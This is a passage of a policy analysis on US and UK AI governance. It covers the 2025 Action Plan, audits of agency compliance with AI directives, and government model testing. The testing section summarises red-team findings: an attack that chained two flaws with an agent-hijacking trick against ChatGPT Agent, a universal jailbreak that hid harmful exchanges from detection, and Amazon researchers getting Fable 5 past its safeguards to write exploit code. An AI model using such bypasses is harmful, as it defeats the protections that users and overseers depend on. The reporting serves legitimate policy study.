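### The 2025 Action Plan

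The January 2025 order also made the three reviewers responsible for the AI action plan. By the time they published it in July, the three were Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. OSTP staff, including Dean Ball, did much of the drafting. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of both Kratsios and Sacks, says Kratsios assisted Sacks.

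The plan has less legal force than its official look suggests. It assigns work to particular agencies, and CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research center, built a tracker of the responsible and supporting offices for its main provisions. But the plan calls these items "recommended policy actions", as GAO noted. Trump had asked for a plan, and the people who wrote it had no power to command the departments it named. Some of the ideas also needed money or legislation from Congress. Recommendations are also quicker to agree on, because agencies have less reason to oppose something they can later ignore.

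Several of the plan's items concern severe risks. One recommends that the Commerce Department's testing center work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Another would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders and verify customers. This requirement is close to Biden's policy, although Trump had told OSTP in May 2025 to revise or replace that policy's framework. The plan also recommends adding AI to the government's procedures for responding to cyber incidents.

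On the day the plan was released, Trump turned other parts of it into three executive orders, on building data centers faster, exporting American AI, and keeping "woke AI" out of the government. The export order required the commerce secretary to set up a program within 90 days. None of the orders was mainly about severe risks, so advisers who cared about those had to rely on agencies choosing to follow a recommendation.

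### What outlasted Biden's order

Much of the 2023 programme survived the change of president, some of it under new names.

| Part of the programme | What happened | Did a law require it? | Money or staff | Did companies use it willingly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models | Revoked | No, a law only allowed it | Existing survey staff | No |
| White House AI Council | Revoked | No | None of its own | No |
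| AI Safety Institute | Renamed in 2025 and 2026 | No | Both | Yes |
| OMB's memoranda on AI | Rewritten in April 2025 | Yes, in broad terms | OMB staff | Not meant for them |
| DNA screening framework | Trump ordered a rewrite in May 2025 | No | Tied to research funding | Some did |
| Agencies' inventories of their AI | Kept | Yes | Agency staff | Not meant for them |
| Chief AI officers | Kept | No | Agency staff | Not meant for them |
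| NIST's guide to managing AI risks | Kept | Yes | NIST staff | Yes |

Everything in the table that Congress had required survived in some form. The inventories had extra protection because Trump, in his first term, had ordered agencies to keep them. Legal permission alone did not protect the reports on AI models, which the Defense Production Act allowed the government to collect but did not require.

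Congressional funding explains at most part of the AI Safety Institute's survival under Trump. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 to set up the institute and approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it, according to Fortune (2026). The first sum may have helped the institute survive, but the second came a year after Trump took office, too late to explain why it had lasted until then.

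Staff matter too, but they were not enough to save the reporting survey, which lapsed even though the Commerce Department had people who could run it. Chief AI officers are better evidence that staff matter, since no law created the post across the government. The officers were already in place when OMB rewrote its memoranda, and the new administration wanted someone in each agency to speed up the use of AI.

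Industry use is the most convincing explanation for the testing center's survival. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. A president who disliked regulation could keep that arrangement without forcing companies to do anything. CSIS judged that Trump's 2026 order on early access largely extended what companies already did to more federal agencies.

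A simpler possible explanation is that Trump kept what he liked. The surviving parts either applied only to the government or were voluntary for companies, while the reporting requirement was the one firm duty on AI developers in the table. Trump's handling of another Biden order supports this reading. Biden signed it six days before leaving office, to get more AI data centers built. Trump left it in force until July 2025, then replaced it with his own order on speeding up data centers.

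Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an adviser who expects a hostile successor should look for a law that requires the work or, failing that, design something companies will want to keep using.

Some of the revoked ideas came back. In May, Fortune (2026) described Trump's AI team as close to carrying out many Biden-era policies, and the Congressional Research Service found that certain tasks in the June order resembled those in Biden's. But the largest developers can decline to take part under the 2026 order, whereas in early 2024 they had to answer the Commerce Department's questions about their safety tests.

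## What agencies did with AI directives

A directive can survive a change of president and still achieve nothing if agencies don't carry it out. Since 2022, researchers and government auditors have checked item by item what agencies did with several sets of AI directives. Agencies had done little about the earliest ones, did much better with Biden's October 2023 order, and have a mixed record on Trump's 2025 Action Plan. Almost everything the reviewers counted was an output, and none of them measured whether anyone had become safer.

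### The directives of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, made the first systematic check of whether agencies had carried out AI directives. They divided two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 instructions, each built around a phrase such as "shall publish" or "shall review". In October and November 2022 they searched public documents for signs that somebody had carried out each one. They counted late work as done and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear.

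By their count, agencies had carried out 12 of the 45 instructions, or 27%, and had failed to carry out 7. The researchers couldn't tell what had happened to the other 26. (The paper's main text gives 11 for the first figure, but its breakdown by directive adds up to 12. Its summary says only that the share was below 40%.)

The law had the most confirmed failures. Four of its six requirements had deadlines, and agencies missed all four. For example, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, had not created a job category for AI specialists. Statutes protected several AI programmes when Trump returned in 2025, but this one had not made agencies act on time.

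One of the two orders required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing which of those powers covered AI. Dividing AI regulation among existing agencies, as Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force suggested in 2026, would require that information. OMB issued its instructions for the plans about 16 months late and did not say which agencies had to write one. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee responsible, got no answer, and estimated that the requirement applied to 41 agencies.

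Only 5 of the 41 agencies had posted a plan by November 2022, a year and a half after the deadline. The Departments of Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security were among those that had not. The Energy Department counts as having complied, although it filled in every section of its plan with "None". The Department of Health and Human Services also counts as having complied, and its plan listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI, directly or indirectly, and four regulatory actions it intended to take.

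The other order required agencies to publish yearly inventories of the AI they used. Of the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 had published no inventory. The published inventories had gaps. Homeland Security's left out the face-recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, although the agency had a public website about it.

GAO examined the same kinds of duties a year later and, in December 2023, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies to get them to finish what existing directives required. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations. Ten agencies had told GAO they agreed with its advice, so at least seven of those had not carried out any recommendations. The completed items were modest; for example, the personnel office listed the government's staff rotation programmes and worked out how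 they could spread AI expertise.

Some of these failures happened because OMB issued its guidance on AI late. The 2020 law required agencies to write plans for following the guidance, which they couldn't do until OMB issued it. Congress had wanted it by October 2021, but OMB published it in March 2024.

### Biden's order and the White House's count

By Stanford HAI's count, Biden's order contained 150 requirements, and 21 were due in the first 90 days. In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had met all of the order's 90-day benchmarks, according to GovExec's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024).

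Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) looked beyond the White House's fact sheet for evidence that the 21 directives had been carried out, using announcements, official documents and news reports available by February 8. It confirmed 11 as complete and found 8 in progress, but could not confirm the other two. For instance, the White House said the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, but the paper found no other evidence of the group.

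Much of the disagreement was about when a task is finished. The White House marked the requirement to make companies report on their models as complete once the Commerce Department had begun its survey. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress in its line-by-line tracker, because the department had not said which companies had to answer and would need to keep collecting and assessing the reports. The White House also counted a study of AI and biological risks as complete when the Pentagon signed a contract for it. Stanford HAI marked that as in progress too, because the study's committee was still forming. The White House had a fair case on the study, because the order gave the Pentagon a deadline for the contract but not for the study itself.

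By day 180, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House said were complete. The tracker was last updated in June 2024, seven months before Trump revoked the executive order, so there is no comparable figure for the rest of the time the order was in force.

GAO found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements due by March 2024, according to a summary of the audit in Longterm Wiki's *GAO*. These included setting up the White House AI Council and writing a plan to recruit AI specialists. Most of the requirements fell to OMB and other central offices, which did not have to wait for dozens of agencies to respond.

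### Chief AI officers

OMB's March 2024 memorandum required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with its rules on their use of AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) covered 266 agencies, using public information up to October 20, 2024.

Thirty-five large agencies had the best results. Of these, 24 are covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law that gave OMB more authority over their financial management, and the other 11 are independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Thirty of the 35 (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement about their use of AI, and 94% had publicly named a chief AI officer, compared with 30% of all 266 agencies.

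The new officers had little time or money for the job. Of those publicly named, 89% already had another main post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer. Only one agency hired someone from outside government. Just over half of the officers had worked in technology outside government, but few of those seem to have specialised in AI.

In their fiscal 2025 budget requests, 65% of agencies asked for no money specifically for AI, though uncertainty about the overall federal budget may have discouraged some of them. Excluding the Pentagon, those that did ask wanted an average of $270,000 for their chief AI officer's office, which might pay for one or two people. The Pentagon asked for $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, whose office also builds and buys AI systems.

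An AI officer who is also the agency's chief information officer already has staff, influence over the technology budget and a place in senior meetings. A full-time AI officer with $270,000 would have to ask somebody else for all three. But a chief information officer has to divide their attention between AI and other duties, from replacing old computers to keeping the payroll running.

The plans show how quickly compliance thins out as the tasks get harder. Of 42 agencies that filed one:

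- 37 mentioned an internal committee to govern AI;
- 25 reported writing guidance for staff on generative AI;
- 14 said they had set up safeguards and oversight for it;
- 9 explained how the safeguards worked.

Twenty-eight of the 42 also named obstacles to using AI responsibly, most often a shortage of money, expertise or technical infrastructure. An officer with no budget can convene a committee and write guidance, but needs skilled people to test an AI system before staff rely on it. Most of these officers had not asked Congress for any such people.

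### Two action plans

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, audits the 103 recommendations in Trump's 2025 plan. As of August 27, 2026, the administration had completed 7, partly carried out 54, and was working on 9. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33.

Calling the seven recommendations "complete" is generous, because it means that the administration had produced the public document or programme each one asked for, whatever happened afterwards. The Wilson Center found the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing an "administrative artifact", and less where the work depended on construction, new money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

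The export program is typical. The Commerce Department set it up and received 78 applications, but by the end of August it had not announced which packages of American AI technology it would support. The Energy Department had picked four federal sites for data centers, but the auditors found that none was finished. They blamed the delays mostly on how hard building in America has become. That is a reasonable explanation for a delayed power line, but it doesn't explain why the Commerce Department couldn't choose among 78 applications in a year.

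When the plan came out, CSET noted that it focused on near-term actions, many of them drawn from more than 10,000 responses to a public request for ideas. A year is therefore a fairer test of this plan than of a long-term strategy.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan is closer to pure advice. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur advising the government from outside, wrote its 50 recommendations, and ministers then committed to act on them. In January, ministers reported that they had met their commitments on 38 of the 50, in a UK government progress report also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Anyone can track progress on a public dashboard, but ministers decided both what to promise and when they had delivered it.

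The report describes some projects that were already in use and others that had barely begun. NHS hospitals were using AI to help read a third of their chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The government had designated five "AI Growth Zones" for data centers, but still had to get them "from designation to delivery." It had also announced an £11 million fund for better ways of checking AI systems, but applications would not open until the spring.

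Action on 38 items out of 50 is about as good a response as an outside adviser could expect, but the count doesn't show how much of this Clifford caused. For example, Britain had started its AI testing institute in 2023 and would probably have kept funding it without him.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Put side by side, the results seem to show British ministers beating American ones by a factor of ten.

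| Directive | What the checkers counted | Who judged | Evidence up to | Fully done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders and a law, 2019–2020 | 45 instructions | Academics | November 2022 | 12 (27%) |
| Biden's order, day 90 | 21 requirements then due | Academics | February 2024 | 11 (52%) |
| Biden's order, day 180 | 69 requirements due and claimed as complete | Academics | May 2024 | 49 (71%) |
| OMB's 2024 memorandum | Plans or statements from 35 large agencies | Academics | October 2024 | 30 (86%) |
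| GAO's 2023 advice | 35 recommendations | GAO | July 2025 | 4 (11%) |
| UK action plan | 50 actions | The government itself | January 2026 | 38 (76%) |
| US Action Plan | 103 recommendations | A think tank | August 2026 | 7 (7%) |

These rates can't be usefully compared, mainly because their denominators are so different. GAO's 35 recommendations all concerned things agencies had already failed to do, so a low rate was likely. The 69 requirements at day 180 were ones the White House had already declared complete. The 86% covers only large agencies. Of all 266 agencies in the same study, 55 (21%) had published a compliance plan or statement, although some of the smaller ones may not have had to.

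How partly finished and unverifiable items are counted matters just as much. If Lawrence and colleagues had left out the 26 instructions they could not check, their figure would have been 63% instead of 27%. For the US Action Plan, counting partial work as success and leaving out items nobody could verify raises the figure from 7% to 87%. Stanford's researchers led their first article on the day-90 result with 90%, which included work in progress, but gave 52% in a later summary.

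All of these counts also weight every item equally, so a working group at the Transportation Department counts as much as a legal demand for the largest AI developers' safety tests. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledged this and published their full list so that readers could apply their own weights. They also warned that agencies might start to treat the count as the goal.

Self-reporting raises rates, as the 100% the White House reported at day 90 suggests. Secrecy mostly lowers them, and it affects safety most. The White House said in January 2024 that nine agencies had assessed the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Stanford HAI's researchers could not confirm this, but they accepted that even a list of late agencies might be sensitive, since it could reveal which were poorly prepared.

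This problem will be worse for Trump's June 2026 order. The test and thresholds for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" are classified. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that officials may therefore be able to widen or narrow the government's review without telling the public. The order's deadlines began 30 days after signing, according to TechTarget's timeline. Outsiders can see that a deadline has passed, but not whether the classified test is any good. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), Tess deBlanc-Knowles called the order promising but predicted "implementation headaches". If she is right, the public may not find out about most of them.

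### What became of the safety items

The safety section of Biden's order had 30 requirements. When Stanford HAI's researchers stopped updating their tracker, they had marked 8 as complete and 8 as in progress. The other 14 had no entry, but none was overdue, since 12 had later deadlines and 2 had no deadline.

The eight completed requirements had produced:

- proposed rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which satisfied two requirements with one document;
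- a Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity at banks;
- security guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure;
- an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security;
- a report to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA;
- a research agreement to work out the technical details of that screening.

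All of these are outputs. The proposed rules could have changed what cloud companies did, but the order only required the Commerce Department to propose them, so the department had complied before the rules bound anyone.

The order's more forceful steps came later in its schedule. By July 2024, the Energy Department was supposed to have a plan for building tools to test whether AI models could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. By October, agencies that fund life-science research were to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the screening framework. By December, White House officials were to coordinate moves towards making the infrastructure guidelines compulsory. The tracker, the best-known audit of the order, has no entry for any of these steps. It covers the order's reports and frameworks but stops before most of its requirements were due.

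Outsiders can follow synthetic DNA screening further than any other item. Laboratories order synthetic DNA by post, and a supplier that doesn't check its orders could send somebody part of a dangerous virus. OSTP published the screening framework in April 2024, and the Wilson Center confirmed that it now applies to federal life-science funding. Researchers with federal grants must buy from companies that attest to screening their orders, reporting problems and keeping records. An adviser's document thus became a condition of federal funding, and nothing else in these audits came much closer to changing behaviour.

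The framework is weak because it relies on what companies say about themselves. Biden's executive order directed Homeland Security to design stress tests of the screening, presumably to see whether a dangerous purchase could get through, but the tracker's entry for that task is also blank. Trump's Action Plan called for a way to enforce the requirement and for OSTP to bring suppliers together to share information about suspicious customers, because someone turned away by one company can try another.

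By August 2026 the Wilson Center had found neither of these mechanisms, nor any government-wide replacement for the 2024 framework, which Trump had told OSTP to revise or replace 15 months earlier. Some of the work may be secret.

Lack of power can explain only part of this. OSTP could not enforce a screening rule itself and would have needed the agencies that award the grants to do so. But bringing companies and officials together to agree on how to share information is a coordinating office's job, and it requires no new law and very little money. Competing suppliers may have been reluctant to discuss their customers with each other, or OSTP may have had more urgent work. The plan had given the office many other tasks, most of them about speeding up AI.

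The plan's other safety items have moved further. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists evaluations, national security assessments and research on how AI models work among the plan's priorities. By August 2026 the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, had published several evaluations of Chinese models. However, the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a security standard for AI data centers. The standard would matter if it made models harder to steal, but the draft contains only basic recommendations.

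In the Wilson Center's account, the clearest change in a developer's conduct came from an export control. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported ways of getting around the safeguards on its new model, the administration used the control to temporarily limit foreigners' access to the model. Officials already had the legal power to respond to this technical warning, so they did not need to wait for an agency to work through a list of recommendations.

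The British government gave its AI Security Institute £240 million over several years in the 2025 spending review. The American testing center gets about $10 million a year. The British institute has more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, according to the UK government. These are good signs of capacity, but they are outputs, and the progress report doesn't state how many of the 30 models became safer because of the tests.

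### Why agencies did better after 2023

Agencies' performance seems to have improved under Biden's order, although the headline rates aren't comparable. Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies had completed 5 of the 15 tasks with deadlines in the 2019 order and the 2020 law by late 2022, months or years after they were due. Under Biden's order, the same research group confirmed within two weeks of the deadline that more than half of the first 21 tasks were complete. These early tasks may have been easier, since agencies had started some of them before Biden signed the order, but the difference is large.

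Stanford HAI's researchers credited clearer instructions, more attention from senior officials, and a specific person or office responsible for each task. The audits contain enough detail to roughly test all three explanations.

Clear drafting removed some obstacles to compliance. In 2022, an agency with no inventory might have been ignoring the order or might have had no AI to list, and it was not required to say which. OMB's 2024 memorandum let agencies that used no AI declare so in writing. This made compliance easier both to achieve and to observe, so part of the improvement may be due to better measurement.

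But before 2023, agencies often failed to carry out clear instructions. The 2020 law named a responsible office and a date for each of its four timed tasks, and the offices missed all four deadlines. Under the 2019 order, agencies completed 5 of the 11 tasks with deadlines and 4 of the 12 without, a small advantage for tasks with deadlines. Getting a precise date into an order mostly allows an adviser to point out when an agency has missed it.

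The idea that senior attention affects compliance is better supported. OMB's memorandum gave the same instructions to all 35 large agencies, and nearly all of them named a chief AI officer. But all 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act filed a plan, 19 of them on time, while only 6 of the 11 large independent agencies filed one, 3 of them on time. The obvious difference is that OMB has more control over the first group. Those agencies are also bigger and have more staff to write plans, which may also explain some of the gap.

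At least eight agencies also published an AI inventory, or explained why they had none, after the Stanford researchers first released their results in December 2022. The order's wording had not changed, but journalists and members of Congress had started asking about it. As before, nearly all the agencies that responded were ones over which OMB has extra authority. Congress had also just written the inventory requirement into law, which may have helped, although agencies had not hurried to comply with its 2020 law.

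Biden's order had this kind of attention from the beginning. Bruce Reed held meetings three times a week, so an official who had done nothing would soon have to say so in front of colleagues. Reed had no power to fine an agency or cut its budget, but he worked down the hall from the president, who could dismiss its head.

The case for named officials is weaker. OMB did not tell agencies to appoint chief AI officers until March 2024, so most of the new posts came too late to explain the results at day 90. By autumn 2024, at least three large agencies had a chief AI officer but no plan. Critics nonetheless thought the 2025 Action Plan had neglected the question of who would be responsible, as in the Bloomberg Law commentary *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025). The plan does name agencies, but a recommendation assigned to a department of 40,000 people can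 easily end up with no one responsible for it.

One good piece of evidence for putting a specific person in charge is the Energy Department's 2022 AI inventory. It listed 45 uses of AI, all from three of the department's offices, and each of those offices had one contact person for everything on its list. Another office, which had boasted of more than 60 AI projects, listed none. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that the three offices had put somebody in charge of the inventory and the others hadn't. Doing so may be enough for a dull task that takes a few days.

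Two other changes may have mattered as much as any of these. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just as the first audit was ending, and AI went from a specialist subject to one that every department head needed a view on. The orders also came at different points in each presidency. Trump signed the second of his early orders in December 2020, after he had lost the election, and officials may have doubted that it would last. Biden signed his with almost 15 months left in office. Both changes would have worked largely by making senior people care, so they fit the second explanation better than the other two.

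This result is awkward for advisers because attention is what they control least. They can draft a clear task and suggest who should do it, but someone more powerful has to keep asking whether it is done. Reed's meetings ended with Biden's term. Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan, left the White House within weeks of its publication. A year later, outsiders could find no sign of action on a third of its recommendations.

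## Government model testing as a source of influence

A government tester can report a flaw directly to the developer, so it doesn't always need the president's attention to have influence. Neither CAISI, the testing center at the US Commerce Department, nor Britain's AI Security Institute can block a release or fine a company, but companies have changed their safeguards because of what the two bodies found. There is much less evidence that their findings have stopped a release or changed a government decision.

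### What others can refuse

Testers first need access, which companies give by agreement. Anthropic signed a memorandum in August 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that the partnership was voluntary and that the company kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". A company can decline to sign, or it can sign and then hand over a model so late that testers have only a few days with it.

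The testers choose the tests, but the company controls much of what they need. They want a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and access to the safeguards, preferably with an explanation of how they work, to test those as well. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and "a significant compute allocation". These resources would help CAISSI, which has a small budget, but Anthropic could withdraw them.

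The testers then report privately to the developer and to officials. The developer can dispute the result, or accept it and release the model anyway, and officials can leave the report unread. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments from the classified cyber tests with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to the White House. The government could therefore know about a dangerous capability without telling the company that built the model, leaving the company unable to fix it. The government might have a good reason for this, such as protecting secret test methods.

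Finally, the testers may publish their findings so that outsiders can check them, unless their superiors forbid it.

### CAISSI and its predecessors

The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute to develop what the Commerce Department called "measurement science" for safe AI. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was its head of AI safety. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name it kept until the second half of 2026.

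The center's new name suggested that it would turn from safety to helping the industry grow, but it kept testing models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. They are the basis of the voluntary reviews that Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent encouraged.

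The center lost two directors just as it was taking on this work. Collin Burns, who had come from Anthropic, served four days in April before the administration reportedly pushed him out. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and resigned in July. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November, NIST director Arvind Raman was still running both NIST and the center.

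Fall left when the White House was relying more on the center. Derek Johnson of the news site CyberScoop wrote that its work had become one of the main ways officials decided which models marked a real increase in dangerous capabilities. An acting director who also has a whole standards agency to run is poorly placed to argue with Cabinet secretaries over such a judgement.

Congress has funded CAISI but given it no permanent legal basis. Anthropic (2025) urged Congress to pass a law authorising CAISI permanently, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Companies rarely lobby to expand a body that inspects their products. These two probably find the tests useful and also prefer a tester that can't stop them to a regulator that could.

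### Britain's institute

In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million, and soon appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Unlike most White House advisers, Hogarth could hire researchers and buy computing without first persuading another department to pay for them. The taskforce, later named the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

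The institute recruited from the companies it would test. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined to direct its research. Technical staff can get an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary, although AI companies still pay far more.

CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News. That puts the British institute's budget at about $80 million a year, which fits its 2025 spending-review settlement if the money is spread over four years.

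The British institute has no more legal power than CAISSI. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and no Act of Parliament gives it the power to require a company to provide a model. Sunak said in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that the institute still couldn't test most of the leading developers' models before release, so its funding had not been enough to secure that access.

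Access improved later, and in spring 2026 the institute helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. Britain has little power over an American company, so Anthropic most likely gave the institute access because its testers find things that Anthropic's own staff miss. Funding helps the institute hire people good enough to do this.

### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest cases of testing that changed a safeguard are from 2025. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI's testers found two security flaws that looked harmless at first because other defences blocked them. They combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said in September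 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

The British institute worked on a different part of OpenAI's defences, the safeguards meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons. It sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI said that some led it to make engineering changes and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

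Anthropic described similar work that month. Government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests. The method disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detection missed them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching that one method.

These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in seeming responsive. But a company gains little by inventing a serious flaw in its own product, so the flaws are probably real. In each case the developer made the change after a private report, without an official order or a new White House document.

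This kind of influence has a limit. The companies could make these fixes quickly and keep selling the product. They would find it much harder to act on a finding that a model is too dangerous to release at all, and neither company described one.

### The June 2026 export control

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

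The US government, the British institute and several private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

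On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. They then settled on a restriction, which Trump approved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

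Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign person, including foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices, could use either model. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's legal case was untested. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had told companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau the power to control remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the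 letter.

People who saw the Amazon report disagreed about how alarming it was. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. Anthropic later ran the exploit task on eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could do it.

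A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the dispute. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks had said publicly that the company refused to fix the jailbreak. The officials' one good point was that a bypass that produces something ordinary might, with more work, reach the extraordinary capabilities behind the safeguards. But the Amazon report doesn't seem to have shown anyone doing that, and the testing before launch suggested it would be hard.

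### Whether a testing body's finding played a part

No public evidence shows that a CAISI finding led to the export control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, came closest to claiming such a link when he testified to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He did not say that CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out.

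CAISI would have had less than a day to influence the decision. Its staff might have read Amazon's report overnight and advised Lutnick in the morning, or officials might have drawn on earlier tests of what the model could do. But the known results from testing the model's safeguards supported release. The finding that prompted the government's decision came from Amazon, a private company that could contact senior officials directly.

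CAISI's part in ending the control is better documented. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by June 18 Chris Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic said CAISI agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

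On June 26, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the withdrawal to the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW.

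CAISI's tests probably contributed to Lutnick's reversal, because he needed a technical reason to change course so soon, but it is less clear that they were decisive. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too, its finding was also a reason not to have imposed the control. The public has only Anthropic's summary of that finding, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to choose the most flattering part.

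Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners on June 26, the day of the partial clearance. The company had shown the government what its new models could do and limited the first release at the government's request. Nobody has published a test result behind that request. OpenAI knew, however, that the government had just shut down its main rival's best product.

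| Case | Who found a problem | What the developer did | What the government decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Fixed two flaws within one business day | Nothing |
| Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Government testers | Restructured them | Nothing |
| Fable 5, before launch | Nobody found a universal jailbreak | Released it on June 9 | Did not object, according to a source close to Anthropic |
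| Fable 5, after launch | Amazon | Suspended access, then added a classifier that CAISI tested | Imposed an export control and withdrew it 18 days later |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No published finding | Limited the first release | Asked for the limit |

Developers made fixes in response to the government testers' own findings. When the government itself intervened, it acted on a finding that either came from Amazon or has never been published.

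### Voluntary testing after the control

The episode still made CAISI harder to refuse. CAISI had gained no powers, but it belonged to the same department as Kessler's bureau, which had just used its own. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

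The possibility that a bad test result could take a product off the market may help a tester more than a larger budget would, but it depends on officials being willing to use that power again and on courts allowing it. It could also make companies less open. An engineer who would happily show a weakness to a research partner may hesitate if a bad result could get the product withdrawn that same day.

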